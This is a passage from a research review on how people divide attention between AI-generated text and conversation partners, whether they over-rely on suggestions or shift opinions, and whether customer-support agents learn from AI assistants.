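A draft translation is closer to a live suggestion than captions are, because it gives interpreters words they could say, while captions only show what the speaker has said. In *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, Su and Li showed 14 professional interpreters both kinds of text at once, with slides above them. The interpreters were native Chinese speakers with an average of seven years' experience, and each worked once into English and once into Chinese.

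The professionals spent 38.5% of their fixation time on the captions, 15.5% on the draft translations, and the rest on the slides or elsewhere. They did not treat the draft as a script, even though it scored 98% for accuracy. In interviews, they said that understanding the speaker came first, and the captions helped with that.

The draft translations were also less stable. Chinese puts "students" at the end of the phrase, so at one point the English read "have learned the basic" before the software corrected it to "students who have learned the basic knowledge online". One interpreter said that when the word order changed, "I have to revise my own output accordingly." Conversation aids that start writing before the partner has finished, as SocialMind does, could cause the same problem, because the second half of a suggested sentence may change after the wearer has begun to say it.

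Su and Li found that when the professionals interpreted into Chinese, accuracy was higher where they spent longer on the Chinese draft. One interpreter used the draft to check their understanding of the English, which may help to explain the result. Accuracy was not significantly related to time on the draft when they worked into English, or to time on the captions in either direction. Accuracy averaged more than 7.3 out of 8, which left little room for improvement. The study also had no condition without text, so it can't show that reading the draft caused the higher scores.

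People may use a draft more once they no longer have to listen. Su and Li compare their results with an experiment by Chen and Kruger on consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter starts after the speaker has stopped. Student interpreters spent 64% of their speaking time looking at a machine translation when working into their second language, and 48% when working into their first. The machine translation was complete and did not change, which probably made it easier to use. Someone who reads a suggestion at the start of their own turn is in a similar position, except that the other person is waiting for an answer.

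| Study | Interpreters with usable eye data | Captions or transcript | Draft translation | Speaker's face or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 23 students | 85% | Not shown | 15% |
| Yuan and Wang | 11 trainees | 76% | Not shown | 21% |
| Peng and colleagues | 24 students | About 93% | Not shown | About 4% |
| Su and Li | 14 professionals | 38.5% | 15.5% | Not measured |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because Guo and colleagues' figures leave out time spent looking anywhere else, and Yuan and Wang's come from passages with many numbers and names. The lower figures for professionals may be due as much to the slides as to their experience.

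### How far the comparison with interpreters holds

Interpreters reproduce a speaker's content in another language, so they don't have to decide what they themselves think. These studies therefore provide some evidence about handing over memory and wording, but almost none about what happens when a person reads a suggested opinion and has to decide whether they agree with it.

Captions also show the words the interpreter is hearing, so an interpreter who misses a word can read it on the screen. A suggested reply does not repeat what the partner is saying, so reading it cannot make up for a missed sentence in the same way. People who read suggestions while their partner is talking may therefore miss more than interpreters do with captions.

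In other ways interpreters have the harder task, because they must speak almost continuously while listening. A person in conversation can wait for a pause before reading a suggestion, or ignore it.

The speaker's face probably matters more in conversation, too. The students in Peng and colleagues' study interpreted a recorded speech about as well without seeing the speaker's face, but a recording cannot react when someone looks away. A conversation partner can see the reader's eyes move and may take it as a lack of interest, even if the reader hears every word.

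### Can the other person tell?

Researchers studied this problem well before language models could write suggestions. *ChatAR* (Fujimoto, 2025) cites a 2013 study in which Ofek, Iqbal and Strauss examined how the amount and timing of text on a stationary half-mirrored display disrupted dialogue. A decade later, Cai, Janaka and colleagues designed a smart-glasses menu that appears as a see-through ring around the partner's face. The wearer operates it discreetly with a finger-worn device.

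Fujimoto's system, ChatAR, picks out keywords from the conversation and shows related facts on a headset. It places the text over the partner's face, roughly between the eyes and nose. After the wearer has looked there for five seconds, the text moves down about 10 centimetres, then returns three seconds later. This is meant to make reading look like ordinary eye contact with an occasional downward glance.

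Sixteen students worked in pairs, taking turns to wear a headset that displayed text. The wearer silently read a passage of about 130 Japanese characters, and the partner estimated how much of the time the wearer seemed to be reading. The average estimate was 29% when the text was over the partner's face and 51% when it stayed in a fixed place near the partner's head. Partners also rated the wearer's eye movements as more appropriate when the text was over their own faces, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.1.

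But Fujimoto had told the wearers to read as quickly as they could and to say when they had finished. They were presumably reading for nearly the whole 22 to 24 seconds in both cases, so their partners didn't notice much of the reading. The design made reading less noticeable but no quicker, and wearers found the moving text harder to read. Gaze direction can also be a misleading measure of attention, because an eye tracker that recorded only where the wearer's eyes pointed would have counted reading this text as looking at the partner's face.

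That test did not involve a conversation. In a second experiment, the same 16 students each had two conversations, two minutes long, with an experimenter who knew little about the topic. The experimenter wore the headset both times but had ChatAR's help in only one conversation, and the students did not know what differed.

They rated the experimenter's eye movements at 5.7 with help and 5.6 without, and smoothness at 5.8 with help and 5.9 without. Neither difference was significant. They found the conversation significantly livelier with help (5.8 compared with 5.1). However, one student was unhappy that the topic changed suddenly when the experimenter brought in a new fact from the display.

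This evidence is useful because it comes from the partners. It shows that a practised user can read short cues in a brief chat without partners noticing much difference. It does not show that a new user could do the same, because the only wearer was an experimenter who was skilled with the system and knew when the help was on. Fujimoto did not report gaze data from either experiment or test what the wearer remembered of the partner's words.

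### What wearers say about distraction

In *Augmented Conversation with Embedded Speech-Driven On-the-Fly Referencing in AR*, Jadon, Vaish and colleagues (2024) thought instead that covering the partner's face would spoil eye contact, so their headset system, RealityChat, puts keywords, pictures and maps beside the face. The wearer chooses a keyword by turning their head to point at it. An earlier version showed a running transcript, but test users found it overwhelming.

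Thirteen people used RealityChat in three five-minute conversations with an experimenter, who followed a script. Jadon and colleagues conclude that it reduced distraction compared with searching on a smartphone. They base this on questionnaires and interviews, and the study they describe had no conversations in which participants searched on a phone. Participants were therefore comparing the headset with their memory of using a phone. They also disagreed about whether RealityChat itself was distracting.

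Ten of the 13 participants preferred visual material to text. One of them could take in pictures at a glance but could not read text while taking part in the conversation. This is a problem for suggested replies, since an argument or a tactful refusal is hard to turn into a picture.

Participants also took a ten-question quiz on what the experimenter had said. A quiz tests directly whether they missed anything, which gaze data and ratings of distraction cannot do. But the participants had RealityChat throughout, so there was no unaided score for comparison. Even a poor result could have come from ordinary forgetting.

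There is even less evidence on distraction for SocialMind, the AR assistant that displays suggested replies. Yang and colleagues say it helps wearers without disrupting the flow of conversation. Their trial with 20 wearers used a six-question form that covered satisfaction, delay and willingness to use the system, but not distraction or anything the wearer might have missed. More than 90% found the delay acceptable. Yang and colleagues reported no gaze data and no ratings from the people the wearers talked to.

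Their headline result, a 38.3% improvement in engagement over competing systems, comes from simulated dialogues in which language models played both people and another model scored the suggestions. These simulations did not measure whether a human wearer paid attention.

Some wearers thought they would need training to balance their own thinking with the text on the lens. Others found that the text helped them catch up when they had "zoned out". A display may therefore draw attention away from a partner at some moments and help the wearer return to the conversation at others.

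### Watching the system instead of the person

Attention can also go to checking whether the software is working. *ANCHORNOTE* (Hundiwala and Monroy-Hernández, 2026) studied pairs of students who brainstormed while wearing augmented-reality glasses. When a student recorded an idea aloud, the glasses displayed a live transcript on a virtual sticky note that both students could see, and a language model shortened the transcript to a title of two or three words. The comparison is only partial because AnchorNote shows people AI-generated text while they talk but does not suggest what to say.

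Speaking a note saved students the effort of writing it, but in the first version they spent effort checking whether the glasses had recognised their hand gesture, started recording and recognised their words. One student was "focused on the system rather than the prompt" (the brainstorming topic). In another case, the software transcribed "too much work" as "open sesame", which derailed the discussion. Some students also felt that they had to finish an idea before saying it, because it would immediately become a note.

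Twelve students compared this version with paper sticky notes. Eight of them later tried a second version, which had a button instead of the gesture, clearer signs of when it was recording, and a way to delete notes. They rated each from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Paper notes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 2.92 | 4.17 | 3.63 |
| Interruptions | 2.67 | 5.42 | 3.75 |
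| Smoothness of conversation | 6.00 | 4.08 | 4.88 |
| Connection with partner | 5.50 | 4.33 | 4.38 |

Clearer controls probably reduced the need to monitor the glasses, but the returning students also had practice, and the researchers did not run significance tests on such a small group. Live suggestions seem likely to require similar monitoring, since a wearer may wonder whether the system heard the question correctly or whether a better suggestion is about to appear.

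The students' sense of connection hardly changed between versions, even though they reported fewer interruptions. Part of the problem may have been the glasses, or that the students could look at a shared display instead of each other. Hundiwala and Monroy-Hernández did not track the students' eyes, so the ratings cannot show which.

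## When do people repeat a suggestion instead of thinking for themselves?

A speaker who has read a suggestion still has to decide whether to say it. Three things could lead them to repeat it without much thought. Judging a finished sentence takes less effort than composing one. The other person is waiting, so the speaker has little time to check the suggestion. Reading a fluent sentence can also make the speaker lose a half-formed thought of their own. The evidence comes mainly from people writing essays, judging medical images or following instructions, so it applies only indirectly to conversation.

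### Judging a sentence instead of composing one

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written a short piece on whether social media is good for society. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 had offered a continuation whenever a writer paused for a second or two. The writers did not know that the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side. The interviewer replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking as suggestions appeared.

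Bhat and colleagues describe a three-step process. The writer stops planning and reads the suggestion, asks "do I agree with this?" instead of "what do I think?", and then adapts the accepted text with their own examples and phrasing. One writer described the first step: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

Many writers accept suggestions they only weakly agree with. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them without reading to the end. But a trained writer typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing, and a writer who disagreed with the assistant argued against it but still wrote about the points it had raised.

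Writers said that judging a sentence was easier than composing one, but judging still took time. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). People with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 20 seconds (7.5%) sooner than people writing alone, who took 269 seconds. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds. They would have been visible for only 72 seconds if the writers had paused as often as people without an assistant, so the writers probably spent most of the difference evaluating them.

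The suggestions also affected what people wrote about. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it, and still had 65% higher odds when the researchers counted only words the writers had typed themselves. Some of this association may exist because the model continued what people had already written, so someone who had started on loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the experiment assigned assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections.

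This supports the idea that a ready-made sentence can displace a half-formed thought, at least when the suggestions favor one side and appear at the cursor. The effect may differ in conversation. Writers mostly felt in control because they could edit the text later, whereas two users of the speaking assistant AISA felt that it was manipulating or controlling them. Speakers can't take a sentence back unnoticed, so they may judge a suggestion more carefully, but they have far less time to do so.

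### Does time pressure make people rely more on AI?

Experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended less. In their own experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate for each image. Both times, they had a time limit for half of the images.

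One common way to measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate is to ask how far the person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would have moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found people typically move about 30% of the way. In their own statistical model of the experts' answers, the AI estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

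Giving the AI's estimates about half the weight isn't necessarily over-reliance. That is reasonable for good, independent advice, and the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. The clearer sign of over-reliance was that experts abandoned correct judgements after seeing wrong AI estimates, at a rate of about 7%. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

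The pathology experts had two advantages over a speaker. They had already judged every image alone, while someone who reads a suggestion before forming a view has nothing to compare it with. They could also move part of the way towards the AI's number, which a person who has to answer yes or no cannot do.

Relying on AI may still be the better choice when time is very short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. They had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

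| Time allowed | Better essays came from people who |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | had the chatbot from the start |
| 30 minutes | began without it |

With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered the documents less well. The extra 20 minutes barely improved their essays but substantially improved the essays of people who began alone. A plausible explanation is that early AI help replaced work people would otherwise have done themselves, which is useful only if they have no time to do it. People rated their own critical thinking about the same across conditions, so they may not have noticed this.

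People in a live conversation have much less than 10 minutes to think before replying. By this reasoning, a speaker with nothing to say could do well to use a suggestion. But people know about many important conversations, such as salary negotiations, days in advance. Someone who thinks about their position beforehand is closer to the people who had 30 minutes and began alone, and will also have their own view to check suggestions against. Zhi and colleagues studied essays, so we don't yet know whether this preparation protects speakers from over-reliance.

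### Wrong instructions on a headset

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tested what people do when text on an augmented-reality headset is wrong. Participants worked at their own pace, and their tasks were to mix liquids on a laboratory rig of vessels and pumps, not to hold conversations. The headset displayed a PDF manual and, for most participants, a chat window in which a language model answered spoken questions about the next step, both in text and aloud.

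In Study 1, the guidance was accurate. Half of the 36 participants had the assistant and the manual, and the other half had only the manual. Average trust in the AI or automated guidance was about 3.5 out of 5 in both groups and changed little over three tasks. The assistant did not obviously make the work easier, since workload after the first task averaged 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 20 with the assistant and 4.7 without it. Among people who had the assistant, those who trusted it more reported less workload. Trust may have made the work feel easier, or easier work may have made people trust the assistant more.

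These participants looked at the chat longer than at the manual in every task. In the first task, they averaged 224 seconds on the chat and 151 on the manual. This was not over-reliance, because the guidance was accurate.

In Study 2, another 18 people did the same tasks, but the assistant gave wrong instructions at three of the 16 steps in the first task. The errors were plausible, and the manual, which was correct, opened at the relevant page beside the chat. Eleven people followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. Altogether, participants followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions (39%).

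| Average in Study 2 | Followed at least one wrong instruction (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI before the tasks (out of 5) | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Trust in AI after the first task | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Workload in the first task (1 to 20) | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Time looking at the chat in the first task | 365 s | 291 s |
| Time looking at the manual in the first task | 333 s | 289 s |
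| Steps done correctly in the first task | 69% | 94% |
| Steps done correctly in the second task | 89% | 96% |
| Steps done correctly in the third task | 77% | 88% |

Rejc identifies trust in AI as the most consistent predictor of over-reliance. Participants followed about 2.2 times as many wrong instructions for each additional point of trust they reported. But this analysis used trust reported after the first task, when some participants had already discovered the errors. The two groups' trust differed by only 0.16 points before the task and by 0.75 afterwards. The result may therefore reflect people losing trust once they catch a mistake more than trusting people following bad advice.

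Workload did not predict over-reliance. People who avoided the errors reported no more effort than people who followed them, which counts against the idea that people copy mainly because checking is tiring. But the study is a weak test of that idea because it had few participants and no time limit.

Gaze did not predict who followed wrong instructions either. Across the three tasks, people with higher trust looked somewhat more at the chat and less at the manual, which Rejc interprets as less checking. But people who followed wrong instructions looked at the correct manual slightly longer on average than those who did not, though the difference was not significant. A person can look at the right answer without noticing that it contradicts the AI. Rejc's definition of over-reliance also covers someone who checks the manual and follows the wrong instruction anyway.

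People who followed wrong instructions also did worse in the second and third tasks, when the guidance was accurate again. They may have been less careful or less skilled to begin with. In the first task, the wrong instructions they followed directly account for only about 12 of the 25 percentage points separating the groups.

Early errors may also lead to under-reliance later. After the first task, trust averaged 2.6 in Study 2, compared with 3.5 among people who had the assistant in Study 1. It did not recover over two later tasks with accurate guidance. The two studies recruited different people at different times, and those in Study 2 began with slightly lower trust, so the errors may not explain the whole gap.

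These participants followed 39% of wrong instructions even though no one was waiting for them and the correct answer was beside the chat. A speaker with a waiting partner and nothing to check against could follow even more bad suggestions. But the participants had never used the rig and knew little that would help them judge the assistant's instructions. People in conversation usually know more about their own lives and opinions, so they should find it easier to reject a suggestion that gets these wrong.

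### When people ignore the AI

People also ignore AI output, sometimes with good reason. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 staff at a Chinese power company's call centre. The staff used an AI assistant that transcribed calls live, drafted records and labelled the customer's emotions. One worker used the transcript to find addresses mentioned earlier in a call and said, "I really can't do without it." When his headset failed and he could no longer hear a customer, he read the transcript and kept answering.

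Most of the staff ignored the emotion labels. One said the software based them only on customers' volume and often labelled normal speech as a bad attitude. Staff also felt they could easily hear a customer's emotions themselves. If the labels were as unreliable as staff said, ignoring them was reasonable and does not count as under-reliance. The staff seem to have relied on the software to remember things while still making their own judgements.

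Usefulness may have mattered as much as accuracy. The transcript broke up phone numbers, was less reliable with accents and sometimes stopped partway through long calls. But it reduced how much workers had to type and remember, whereas an emotion label saved them very little effort. Staff liked the draft records less when trimming them took longer than typing a short note would have. This evidence comes from interviews at one site, without usage logs, so it cannot show how often staff ignored a correct label.

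An older trial of emergency calls in Copenhagen shows under-reliance more clearly. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a machine-learning model that analyzed calls in 2018 and 2019. When the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it.

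The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Yet the alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, and they missed 22 arrests despite an alert.

Dispatchers under-relied on the alerts in those 22 cases, but ignoring alerts was often right, because more than 80% were false. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that following every alert, across all the calls the model processed, would have caught 54 more arrests and triggered 1,519 more full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest caught, a ratio that some emergency services might well accept. The false alarms may explain why dispatchers didn't respond to the alerts more, although the trial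 did not establish their reasons.

The trial also had limited room to find a benefit, because it included only cardiac arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of those without help. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that AI-assisted dispatcher systems are now in use around the world.

After this kind of alert, the dispatcher still had to question the caller, send an ambulance and take responsibility if the alert was wrong, whereas a suggested reply completes the speaker's immediate task. People may therefore repeat a mediocre suggested reply more readily than they act on a good warning, though neither study compared the two.

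### Changing opinions as well as words

A person can repeat a suggestion without believing it. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether beliefs change too. They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say that they held the opinion it favoured.

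A follow-up published in March 2026 extended this to topics such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that in two experiments with more than 2,500 people in total, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

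The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Researchers using an adherence score, as they might for customer-support agents, would have found no influence on these people. Reading the argument may have persuaded them, or it may have directed their thoughts to one side of the question.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that people who do use the text may also be persuading themselves, since arguments tend to persuade us more when we have developed them ourselves. A writer who accepts a general claim and adds an example from their own life has helped develop the argument. Something similar could happen in conversation if a speaker reads out a reason and the other person asks them to defend it. But the other person may also point out a flaw that the speaker had missed, which could make the reason less persuasive to the speaker.

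Warnings may help only if they are specific. In the follow-up, people remained susceptible after a disclaimer similar to the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. In another experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 people talked to ChatGPT about economic policy while it tried to change their minds. Some had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. As the title indicates, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased. The two studies are hard to compare because one model argued openly and the other completed sentences. Still, unlike a general notice about mistakes, a warning about the direction of a bias gives people something specific to look for.

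Both writing experiments used models that the researchers had deliberately biased, and measured opinions soon after people had written their essays. They show that suggestions can change opinions, but not that ordinary suggestions during live conversation do so or that the change lasts.

### When does borrowing an opinion become "belief offloading"?

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, propose a way to tell a passing influence from a lasting one. They define belief offloading, a special case of cognitive offloading, as using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief, whether intentionally or not. Unlike stored information such as a phone number, a belief also guides what a person does and what else they conclude.

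Their account has three conditions:

1. **Uptake.** The person comes to believe something at least partly because of the AI's output.
2. **Formation.** They reason from the belief or act on it.
3. **Integration.** The belief lasts and goes on guiding them in other situations.

In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it recommends Waitrose, a relatively upmarket supermarket. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly, and in time both they and other people come to see them as somewhat posh. Without the chatbot, they might have chosen Aldi, a cheaper chain.

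The tenant whose lens shows "Accept, this is below market rate" meets the first two conditions if they say yes because of the text and believe it. If they forget the claim by evening, they have deferred to the AI once. They also meet the third condition if they tell friends for the next year that rents in the area are higher than theirs, and use this belief to decide whether to move. A tenant who says yes only to end an awkward silence may not have formed a belief.

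Guingrich and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what counts as belief offloading. Their formal definition requires all three conditions, but they later say that the first two may be enough and that the third marks when the belief becomes stable. The choice of definition affects whether the writing experiments count as evidence of belief offloading. Those experiments found that people's stated opinions moved, which fits the first condition and perhaps part of the second, but they did not test the third. Guingrich and colleagues' paper is conceptual and reports no data, so how often belief offloading happens is unknown.

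To test for it in conversation, researchers would need to ask people about a subject before they used live suggestions, soon afterwards, and weeks later with the suggestions switched off. A comparison group would need to hear the same claims from a person, because people also pick up lasting beliefs from friends and colleagues.

### Why people may keep using suggestions that save no time

Using AI can feel easier without being quicker. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long simple tasks would take. Another 836 people did the tasks, alone or with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The 24 tasks included naming Olympic medallists, finding spelling mistakes and summarising an article.

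People expected AI to save about 68 seconds per task, but on average it saved no significant amount of time. It made the harder tasks 26 seconds faster but did not speed up the easy ones. People accurately predicted how long they would take without help, but underestimated their time with AI by almost a minute. They made this mistake much less with human help, expecting a highly intelligent person to save them only 17 seconds.

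People lost little time waiting for the model, which took 2.9 seconds to answer on average. They lost most of it writing the request and dealing with the reply. On one logic problem, the model's answer was wordy and hard to follow, and people took almost two minutes longer with AI than without it. A faster model would therefore not have helped much, though suggestions that appear automatically would remove the need to write a request.

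AI saved little time, but people rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale when they used it. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake this ease for speed. They also raise the possibility of a feedback loop, in which people use AI because they expect it to save time, and using it makes their estimates of the time saved even less accurate.

The study did not test that loop, because nobody used the AI over a long period and the people who made the predictions were not the ones who did the tasks. But people who used AI often were no better at predicting its speed than people who used it rarely, which suggests that experience alone may not correct the mistake.

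If the illusion carries over to conversation, a speaker could believe that suggestions help them reply faster when they are replying more slowly, as Chen and colleagues' volunteers did with whispered suggestions. The pause may be more noticeable to the other person, who waits in silence while the speaker reads.

People who understood that an aid saved them no time might still sensibly use it to save effort. The illusion of saving time matters more when someone accepts a worse reply because they think they are getting it faster. In Yu and colleagues' data, people who said that thinking was not their idea of fun expected AI to save the most time. The link was weak, but it suggests that people who are especially keen to hand over their thinking may also overestimate what they gain by it.

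## Do people who converse with AI suggestions learn from them?

Learning from live suggestions should show up in tests of unaided performance before and after people use them. A comparison group that never had the suggestions matters too, because most people get better at a job or a language with practice anyway. The effect of the aid is the difference between the two groups' progress:

effect on unaided performance = change among people who used the aid − change among people who never had it

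Suppose that new sales staff hold a test conversation alone when they start work and again three months later.

| Group (invented) | Score at the start | Score after three months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used live suggestions at work | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Never had them | 50 | 65 | +15 |

Both groups improved, but the suggestions reduced the first group's gain by 5 points. A researcher who tested only that group might wrongly conclude that the suggestions had taught people something.

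One large study of customer-support agents came near to this test by accident, because the software sometimes crashed.

### What customer-support agents gained

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by typed chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small businesses in the United States. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents could handle several at once.

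The assistant used a language model from OpenAI's GPT family. It followed each chat and showed the agent possible replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", along with links to the company's technical documents. Agents could send a reply unchanged, edit it or ignore it. Customers could not see the assistant. Its developers had trained it to favour the kinds of reply that the company's best agents wrote, so new agents regularly saw good examples.

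Agents got the assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each first had to attend a three-hour training session, but only two people ran these sessions, and managers tried not to send a whole team at once. Colleagues doing the same work therefore often started weeks or months apart. This let the researchers compare how agents changed after getting the assistant with how those who did not yet have it changed, adjusting for time in the job. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because managers chose who went first, but the results were similar when the researchers compared 22 agents from a small randomised pilot with colleagues who did not yet have the assistant.

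With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of about 0.3 from roughly two. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not gain. Chats also sped up most, by 15%, on the problems an agent had met least often, compared with 10% on the most familiar ones. Suggestions seem to have helped most where agents lacked experience.

After two months, new agents who had the assistant from their first day were resolving 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a "learning curve" because the agents may simply have been following the suggestions rather than learning.

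The same problem affects their analysis of what agents wrote. They scored pairs of texts from 0 to 1 for similarity in meaning. The score for the least and most skilled agents' messages stayed at about 0.55 without the assistant and rose to 0.61 with it. Agents' English also became clearer and more like a native speaker's. But the assistant wrote some of the scored text, so these changes do not show that agents could write better on their own.

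### Did agents who followed more suggestions gain more?

The company that made the assistant counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. By this measure, agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of the monthly figures fell between 23% and 50%. Agents may have been right to ignore most suggestions, since some were probably wrong or irrelevant.

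The researchers divided agents into fifths by their adherence to the suggestions in the first month. Productivity rose by about 10% in the least adherent fifth and by close to 25% in the most adherent. Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gain, but agents chose how many to follow, and those with the most to gain may have followed more. New agents, for example, had an initial adherence of 37%, compared with 30% for agents with more than a year's experience.

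Agents also followed suggestions more often over time, especially those who had followed few at first, and after five months experienced agents followed them as often as new agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that sceptical agents came to value the suggestions. That is plausible, but agents would also have followed more suggestions if they had found accepting a passable reply easier than writing a good one.

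### What happened when the suggestions stopped

The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours, once because an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. During these failures, agents worked without it. The researchers used the company's records of the largest failures to find the affected chats. They had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so they measured how long each chat took.

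When the assistant was working, chats became 10 to 15% shorter almost as soon as agents started using it. During outages, when agents had no suggestions to follow, those who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than they had been before they got it. Those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

At first, agents were faster mainly because they had the suggestions in front of them, but over the months they could do more of the work without them, which is roughly what we would expect if they were learning. During outages, agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month showed large gains, while those who had followed few showed none, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying a reply and seeing how the customer reacted, so an agent who never tried the more sympathetic wording could not find out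 that customers liked it.

These results call for caution because outages were rare and did not happen at random, so the chats they affected may have been unusual. The estimates are also noisy. Taken literally, they mean that agents sped up by 15 to 25% during outages, more than they did with the assistant working. Reading suggestions takes time, so agents could conceivably have been faster without them, but a difference in the kinds of chat seems at least as likely. Different outages also affected agents at different stages, so the apparent improvement between one month and three could partly reflect which outages they faced.

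The comparison by adherence has a further weakness, because agents chose how many suggestions to follow. Keen agents may have followed more suggestions and also learned faster from everything else, including their weekly coaching sessions.

Chat length is also a limited measure of skill. An agent can finish quickly by solving the problem or by giving a poor answer, and the outage analysis could not distinguish the two. It also could not show what the agents had learned. They may have become better at asking questions, which would help in many conversations, or they may have memorised the fix for a common payroll error. Because they worked in text, they may even have saved useful replies to paste in later, which a speaker could not do.

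Even with these limits, the outages are evidence that a few months of AI suggestions did not leave these agents unable to cope alone. The 2026 review *When AI performs, what remains?* cites the outages as a reason to call the workplace evidence mixed, since people in experiments such as those in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did worse at arithmetic and reading once they lost the AI.

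One possible explanation is that the agents never stopped practising. Even when the assistant was working normally, it made no suggestions in 30 to 40% of chats, and agents did not use most of the suggestions it did make, so they must have written many of their replies themselves. The result may not apply to someone who reads a suggestion at every turn and says most of them aloud, because they would get much less practice.

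### Did the best agents rely on it too much?

The most skilled agents had little to learn from an assistant trained on work like theirs. Their chats did not get shorter, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. Yet their adherence to the assistant's suggestions rose as fast as everyone else's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have relied too much on the assistant, accepting adequate replies when they could have written better ones, or that the suggestions may have distracted them.

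We can't tell from average quality which explanation is right. To show over-reliance, researchers would have to compare the suggestions that top agents accepted with what those agents would have written themselves.

A later trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar decline and looked more closely at the cause. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed four weeks in early 2024 when the company gave an assistant to a randomly chosen group of about half of 5,940 customer-service agents, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, while agents exchanged typed messages with an average of between two and three customers at a time.

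Access to the assistant slightly raised customer ratings overall but lowered them by 0.28 points out of 5 among agents who had started in the top fifth. These agents' customers were also a little more likely to return with the same problem within three days.

Some of the contrast between strong and weak agents may not be real, because agents with unusually high ratings one month tend to score lower the next, and those with unusually low ratings tend to score higher, whatever tools they have. Ni and colleagues say they compared top agents with and without the assistant, which should remove this problem. But by their estimates, using the assistant in every chat would raise the weakest agents' ratings by 2.1 points on a five-point scale. That is hard to believe, and it makes the figures for the top agents less certain too.

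Ni and colleagues found little evidence that over-reliance explained the decline. Top agents used a suggestion in 18% of chats, compared with 39% among the lowest-rated agents. The top agents were also slightly less likely to use one when the assistant seemed to have misunderstood the problem (15.5% of those chats, compared with 19.7% of the others). The researchers attributed the decline to disrupted work instead. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer and replied more slowly later in the conversation.

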